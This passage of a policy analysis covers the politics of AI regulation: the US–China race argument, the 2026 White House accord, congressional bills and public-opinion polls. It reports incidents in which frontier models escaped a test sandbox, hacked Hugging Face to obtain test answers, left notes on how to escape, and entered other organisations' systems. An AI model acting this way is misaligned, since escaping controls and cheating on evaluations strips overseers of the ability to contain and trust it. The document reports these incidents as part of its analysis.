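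He is less convincing about the cost of rules. He cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test products under supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40%, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, so they may have been more promising to begin with. Typical approval times for new American medicines fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after 1992, but that was when drug companies began paying fees that let the regulator hire more reviewers. This suggests that faster review requires money for staff.

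He also presents as evidence about AI a finding that 57% of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main spur to growth, but it comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. His examples show that good rules can be cheap, but none of them measures the cost of testing a frontier model before release, which is the kind of requirement in dispute.

He supports the premise about security mostly with reasoning. He argues that unregulated AI would soon give adversaries better tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, then help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. If dangerous abilities spread as quickly as useful ones, being first protects a country for only a few months.

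But fast diffusion also weakens the case for national rules. If American developers must stop their models from helping with weapons, and six months later a foreign company releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the American rule has delayed the danger by six months. That time is valuable if the authorities use it, for instance to start screening DNA orders. The limits of national rules are a reason for agreements between countries, but Abiri thinks the race undermines those as well. He notes that when 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, the only binding commitment was to meet again.

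### The China argument as a lobbying tool

Abiri thinks that bad arguments for deregulation survive because they serve powerful interests. The best evidence is that companies disagree about how to beat China, and each favors the policy that would help its own business. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology, which for Nvidia means selling chips abroad. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers and does not sell chips, wants tighter controls.

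Nvidia had opposed a Biden rule on exports of advanced chips and some AI models. In May 2025 the US government dropped it, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation", Kharon reports. Biden's officials had defended the rule as necessary for national security.

OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and uses the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on the data used to train models. Google cited the "global AI competition" in asking for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race and warned that state laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose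 policies that would let China gain "global AI superiority".

Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, which has its own interest in this debate, but the article also criticises Anthropic's chief executive for spreading the story of a race. Its examples show that companies use the race argument, but they are weaker evidence of whether it works. The argument failed with the Senate in July 2025, and Newsom did not repeat it. It did better with the White House, where several officials had worked for or invested in the companies making it and so may have needed little persuading.

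Companies can also be sincere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Losing the lead could itself make everyone less safe if the new leading company answered to a government that cared less about safety. The leading country also gets a warning that countries behind it do not. According to the White House's plan, dangers in American models are a preview of what rivals will have soon.

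Both arguments are good reasons to want a lead, but not to drop safety tests. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions, and an American company has to test its own model to learn what a rival's model will be able to do.

### Which rules fell and which survived

The table lists twelve AI rules that legislators or governments proposed, adopted or attacked during these years.

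| Rule | Outcome | Role of the race argument | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting of safety tests | Revoked, January 2025 | Justified the replacement | Hostility to Biden's orders |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Used by opponents, not by Newsom | Design of the bill, lobbying |
| Virginia's bill on AI decisions | Vetoed, March 2025 | None in the reason quoted | Cost to small firms |
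| EU liability directive | Withdrawn, 2025 | Part of the background | No agreement for over two years |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Stated aim | Standards not ready |
| UK AI bill | Delayed | Fear of losing investment | Plans for a broader bill |
| Existing US state laws | Survived the Senate's ban, 2025 | Main argument against them | – |
| California's SB 53 | Adopted, 2025 | Did not prevent it | – |
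| EU duties for general-purpose models | Began on time, 2025 | Did not prevent them | – |
| EU ban on "nudifying" AI | Adopted, 2026 | Did not prevent it | – |
| South Korea's AI act | In force, 2026, with fines suspended | May have softened it | – |
| China's generative AI measures | Adopted, 2023, without blanket licensing | May have softened them | – |

Four rules in the table fell, two were late, and six survived or were created. The table omits Japan's law and Britain's renamed institute because neither imposed or removed a binding duty. It also omits rules that officials never drafted because they expected them to fail, so it probably understates the effect of the race.

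Cost explains some of the pattern. California's governor rejected the expensive bill and signed the cheap one. The EU postponed duties that would have affected a very large number of companies but kept those for the few that build general-purpose models. The American reporting order is an exception. It was revoked even though it was among the cheapest rules on the list, which is further reason to attribute its end to party politics.

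Visible victims explain at least as much. The rules that best withstood the race argument protected children, performers, and people depicted in fake nude images. Nobody could yet point to a person killed by the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Accidents were also the biggest cause of Japan's robot rules in the 1980s.

A general dislike of regulation is the rival explanation hardest to separate from the race. In the United States, Trump also cut rules in fields with no foreign competitor, so the AI decisions look like one part of a wider programme. The EU's delay is part of a wider programme too, as the Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify laws on subjects including farming and chemicals. But that whole programme grew out of reports about Europe falling behind America and China. Deregulation and the push for competitiveness are largely the same policy there, so the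 delay to the AI rules can't clearly be attributed to one rather than the other.

In 2025, while Washington and Brussels were postponing or attacking AI rules, South Korea was preparing to enforce its first, and China began requiring labels on AI-generated content that September. This does not fit a simple race to the bottom, in which governments would loosen their rules together.

Of the cases here, the EU's delay comes closest to crowding out, because legislators had already adopted the duties and gave competitiveness as a reason for postponing them. The main reason to doubt this reading is that the standards were missing. If they are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, that doubt will largely disappear.

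## AI safety commitments since June 2026, made while the race continued

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration still treated AI rules mainly as obstacles to winning the race. In June it began to review the most powerful models before companies released them. By December it had persuaded six companies to promise outside audits and had discussed guardrails with China, though its officials kept saying that America had to win.

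The first steps came before any public accident. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In his executive order of 2 June, Trump asked makers of frontier models for up to 30 days' access before release. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that distrusts both the safety and the race narratives, finds the order contradictory because Trump credited American innovation to his refusal to burden it with regulation, then gave the director of the National Security Agency and other security officials the job of reviewing models. He also wrote that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing.

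Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. They had in effect taken two of America's strongest models off the market for eighteen days, even though the government wanted to beat China.

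The Internet Governance Project thinks the June order was a response to the Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws. This inference is plausible, since Trump put security agencies in charge of the reviews. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on an earlier version and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, and a less clear gain in finding them.

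### The Hugging Face breach and the July bills

In July it became public that two frontier models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where OpenAI researchers were testing their hacking skills. The researchers had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to the economist Kenneth Rogoff's *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, in Pearls and Irritations, the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than two million AI models, to get the answers to their test. Nobody noticed for days, and one model reportedly left notes on how later systems could get out of the sandbox more easily.

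Rogoff concedes that the test was unrepresentative and did no serious harm. But supporters of AI rules now had a real case of loss of control, where developers cannot direct or stop what their system does.

Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

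Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, would have placed a similar duty on developers.

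The same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. They had begun work before the breach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The July bill gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in an earlier version. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, supported the shorter deadline in light of that week's events.

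### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, with senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. They agreed on four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
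- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above

The signatories set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have the board committee review its compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

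Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, thinks it has more than moral force. He and other officials said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that outside audits and reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law, and that these consequences rival ordinary government oversight.

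He has a point, because a company that tells investors it has passed a safety audit when it has not may be committing fraud. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for endangering the public, so a company that told its shareholders about a dangerous model would have little to fear from it. The threat also depends on what companies choose to disclose, and unlisted companies usually disclose less. OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face, had just put off selling shares to the public.

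### Three plans for a federal regulator

Three bills, none of which is law, would give such checks legal backing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require the least. The largest developers would have to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, but the bill would set no binding federal standard for how safe a model must be. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing under both bills.

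The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the harm in July came from models under test. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. CAISI could also cap how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

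*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs says in it. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, a long wait when companies release new frontier models every few months.

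Rules that define frontier models by training compute may miss some of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations. A company that had once trained a larger model might still be covered, but its smaller models might not be.

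Opinion in Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and the July bill would still have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. By December none of the three bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

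These bills will be hard to pass. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), is even less likely to pass.

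### Talks with China, and China's export controls

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) did not find that promise in any written statement from the talks.

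An unwritten promise about military AI is nearly impossible to check, because neither army will show the other its software. The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese company's computers, an early warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future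 of Chinese AI* (2026).

Like Biden's chip controls, these rules don't make anyone build AI more carefully. They may keep some people from getting a dangerous tool, but they would also protect Chinese companies' technology from rivals. The exemption for public technology further weakens the safety argument for the rules, since a model that anyone can download is the easiest to misuse.

The table compares the government measures.

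| Measure | Binding? | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews under the 2 June order | No | Security agencies and the Commerce Department | No legal penalty |
| Export controls on two Claude models | Yes, 12 to 30 June | Commerce Department | Export-control penalties |
| White House accord | No | The companies' own teams, boards and hired auditors | No penalty, unless a company misleads investors |
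| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not law | Independent organisations, reporting to Commerce | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Independent organisations, for a new regulator | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties, liability, blocked release |
| US–China dialogue and November talks | No | Nobody | Nothing beyond diplomatic protest |
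| China's draft export controls | Registration now, the rest once final | Commerce ministry | Penalties under Chinese trade law |

Only two of the eight measures have bound anyone so far, and both are export controls.

### Companies that want to slow down

In late July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published a letter, signed by over 100 companies, urging Washington, for the sake of American leadership, not to restrict open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

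Anthropic announced unilateral measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

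The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The effect is probably small because rivals carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. The delay's stated purpose was to give the company extra time for work such as improving security against theft, and the estimate does not count what that work might achieve.

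Models of AI races differ on how rivals would respond to one developer's restraint. In Gan's model, they can speed up, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to ease off if the commitment to caution is convincing. Six weeks is a weak commitment, but Anthropic's announcement at least lets rivals see its restraint.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

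Any such limit needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better prediction lowers the number. Perplexity takes little computation and needs no judge. Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit on text prediction and instead improve its model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. He published Anthropic's own figures anyway and offered to work together on the question.

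No company has yet accepted a limit that a rival can enforce. American law makes that difficult because competitors who agree to restrict what they produce usually break antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

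The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives do not establish one. The suit could still make lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

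Companies avoid this problem if the government sets the limit, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The antitrust suit therefore gives even a company that wants to slow down a reason to favor binding rules.

### Why safety returned

Accidents prompted much of what Congress did. The kill switch bill came days after the Hugging Face breach became public. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the summer's incidents when it asked senators for binding standards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The accord's promise that models will not unexpectedly hack into systems also closely matches the incidents. Japan's robot rules similarly followed Kenji Urada's death, but nobody had died in the AI incidents, and so far Congress has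 only produced bills.

But accidents cannot explain the June measures, because Trump signed his order and the Commerce Department imposed its export controls before the breach was known. National security is a better explanation. Security officials review the models, the export controls were aimed at foreigners, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. Defence officials already worried about the threats named in the accord, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

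Treating AI safety as a security matter let the administration adopt safety measures while continuing to race. Kupor told Axios that the president and everyone else agreed, because "we need to win". This approach treats a dangerous American model as a weapon that an enemy might steal or copy, so guarding it is part of competing. The July ban on foreign mobile robots took the same approach and did not address injuries to workers. The accord is broader, because it also covers models that act against their developers' wishes.

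The security approach reduces openness. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics objected that the reviews had no written standards, that the benchmarks were to be classified and that companies could not appeal.

A rival's willingness to reciprocate explains the least, since the dialogue with China came in September, three months after the first order. If anything, the rivalry had sharpened over the summer, as Chinese companies released strong open models and American executives privately accused them of copying American ones. China's cooperation could still matter later, because it would weaken the argument that American rules only help Beijing.

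### A constraint or a substitute for one

The accord imposes no legal requirements, but some companies may have little choice about cooperating. Critics of the June reviews argued that the government could retaliate against a company that refused, and that business customers might avoid models without federal clearance. This pressure depends on the president's goodwill, so it could disappear without a vote.

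The robot guidelines of 1987 were voluntary too, but the general duty clause backed them. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI. A court might treat the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does, but only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

The accord adds outside auditors to what binding rules already require. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not make them hire an outside auditor. How much the auditors add will depend on who sees their work. Under the accord they report to the company's board, so the public may never learn what they found. Companies also pay their own auditors, a weakness that the July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed by ordering a yearly federal report on the auditors' independence.

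There is some evidence that officials want the accord to replace legislation. Vice President JD Vance spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kupor argued that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete, a fair worry about a technology that changes every few months. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI since 2025, treated the accord as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

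Yet Anthropic also wanted a less strict law than some members of Congress did. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

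So far the accord does not appear to have prevented a law. House leaders had brought none of the summer's AI bills to the floor before Trump and the companies signed it, and the stronger proposals came afterwards. The claim that the accord is a substitute for legislation will be easier to judge in 2027, when opponents of a new bill may cite the companies' auditors as a reason to vote no.

OSHA turned the industry's voluntary lockout standard into a binding rule but left the robot guidelines voluntary. The signatories of the accord agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn their own commitments into law.

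## What the public wants, and whether race talk changes it

The American public has wanted more safety constraints on AI than the government has. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll with a similar result, published eight days after the White House accord.

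Competitiveness framing could help explain this gap by persuading officials that safety rules would make the country lose its lead, even if most voters are not convinced. It could also persuade voters, in which case the gap would be larger without it. Its effect on voters is much easier to study, because pollsters can present the China argument to them and see whether their answers change.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

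The broadest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

Each person saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose one. The proposals could differ in three ways:

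- whether the purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- whether government authorities or technology firms developed the regulation
- whether it applied nationally or internationally

Each participant made nine of these choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because each proposal's features were chosen at random, any feature that made people choose a proposal more often must be one they preferred.

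People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. In roughly 43% of the pairs, however, both proposals had the same purpose, so people had to choose on some other basis. Where the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. This preference is clear but smaller than many American polls suggest.

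The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such surveys, above the usual 5% threshold. The Chinese result became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that correct for under-represented groups. Chinese opinion therefore probably leans slightly towards safety.

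Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries surveyed preferred international regulation. Being in the race may make shared rules less attractive, but two countries are too few to tell.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of the three. Safety's advantage over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, from which most senior officials come. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, officials would be somewhat less keen on safety rules than voters even without any talk of China.

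### What a choice task leaves out

The choices show which features people prefer, but not how much they would give up for them. Someone who would accept a month's delay for safety and someone who would accept ten years would both choose the safety proposal. Every proposal was also a form of regulation, so nobody could choose no regulation.

No proposal included a warning that a rival might get ahead. The results are therefore a useful baseline for what people want before they hear the race argument, but they can't show whether the argument changes their minds.

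Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with comparable descriptions of AI's benefits and risks, because "safety" may be easier to picture than "innovation". About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### The arms-race messages of 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race talk itself in a survey of 2,000 Americans that they published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article, while a control group did not:

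- One article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- Another warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, possibly on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

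The article about staying ahead made little difference. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the call for military investment by 27%. Hawking's very similar warning did not have this effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording, or may be partly due to chance.

Americans weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). According to the survey's appendix, the correlation was only −0.12 even among people who had read Musk's warning. Most people apparently did not think the country had to choose between keeping up with China and cooperating with it.

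This experiment is weak evidence that race talk has no effect. Even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure only the effect of an additional message. They also asked about military spending rather than rules for AI developers.

### Polls that put the China argument to voters

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% of Americans thought it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), so warnings about falling behind have a receptive audience.

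RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. In the survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but RAND did not ask what people would give up for it.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. That question mentioned delay but not losing to China, which opponents of rules usually warn about.

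America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, had tested that warning by July 2024. Its pollsters asked the same question before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limiting rapid AI development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

This poll is the best evidence that the China argument changes voters' minds, and a shift of about 15 points is substantial. But the poll had no comparison group that heard a different argument, and people who answer the same question twice may guess that they are supposed to change their answer. Respondents also heard only one side. Even after the shift, supporters of limits outnumbered supporters of speed by 17 points.

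The result was different when voters heard both sides. In June 2026, pollsters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI rules, told 1,007 likely voters that some leaders wanted to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared that unreviewed models could threaten national security. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 69% chose to focus on safety review and 19% on opportunity. The split was 68% to 20% on a similar question that mentioned slower American innovation but not foreign competitors, so mentioning competitors made no visible difference.

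The China argument was more effective against international agreements. When the same voters read that shared safety standards could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions", 55% supported such agreements and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, the split was 49% to 33%. Some opponents may have distrusted foreign governments in general rather than worried about China. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently and 6 in 10 Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries.

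The table compares these answers with those to two questions that mentioned no rival. One was about a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The other, from *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll, was whether people put safety or innovation first.

| Poll | Cost or rival in the question | For safety | Against, or for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, off switch | None | 86% | 6% |
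| *Trump and AI* | None, only "innovation" | 76% | 12% |
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, safety review | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, shared standards | China continuing without restrictions | 55% | 26% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | None | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China leading the world in AI | 50% | 33% |

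Support for safety tends to be lower when a question mentions a rival. But the policies also differ, so only the last two rows are a direct comparison.

Two other polls in 2026 raised the risk of falling behind, and their results differed. In April, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters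 put particular weight on keeping the lead.

The wording may explain the difference. Voters can favour stricter rules and still hope to keep the lead, but slowing down by definition gives up some of it. The China argument is therefore likely to be stronger against a pause than against safety tests.

### When rivalry increases support for rules

Fear of a rival can also make people want more constraints. In a second June poll, two-thirds of voters preferred keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries, while 21% preferred faster innovation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). The government's export controls and robot ban that summer followed the same logic. With weapons, however, a rival's progress makes people more willing to build. Gallup found that Americans' support for AI-enabled weapons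 depends on other nations developing them first.

Opinion about AI rules can also shift for reasons unrelated to China. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation.

An actual incident can move them the other way. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tried two versions of an argument for worrying about catastrophic risks. The first relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. After the Hugging Face breach, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of what had happened, and the new version had a sizeable persuasive effect. The news itself may have changed people's views between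 the two rounds, but that would also be an effect of the incident.

### Why policy can ignore a majority

Most voters do not choose a candidate because of AI. In March 2026 it ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). *Trump and AI* shows that a politician may lose little by disagreeing with his own voters. In that poll 73% of Republicans put safety first, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Yet 77% of them approved of his presidency, and 42% had no opinion on his handling of AI policy.

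This may be changing. In September, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But voters can prefer such a candidate without being willing to change their vote to get one.

Companies, by contrast, care strongly about particular rules. When most Americans were saying that the government had regulated too little, Google had already complained that policymakers paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", as Abiri notes. A company facing a costly test has more reason to call a senator than a voter who mildly favours the test does. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* uses Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as an example of industry prevailing over voters. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70% of likely voters had wanted state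 and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

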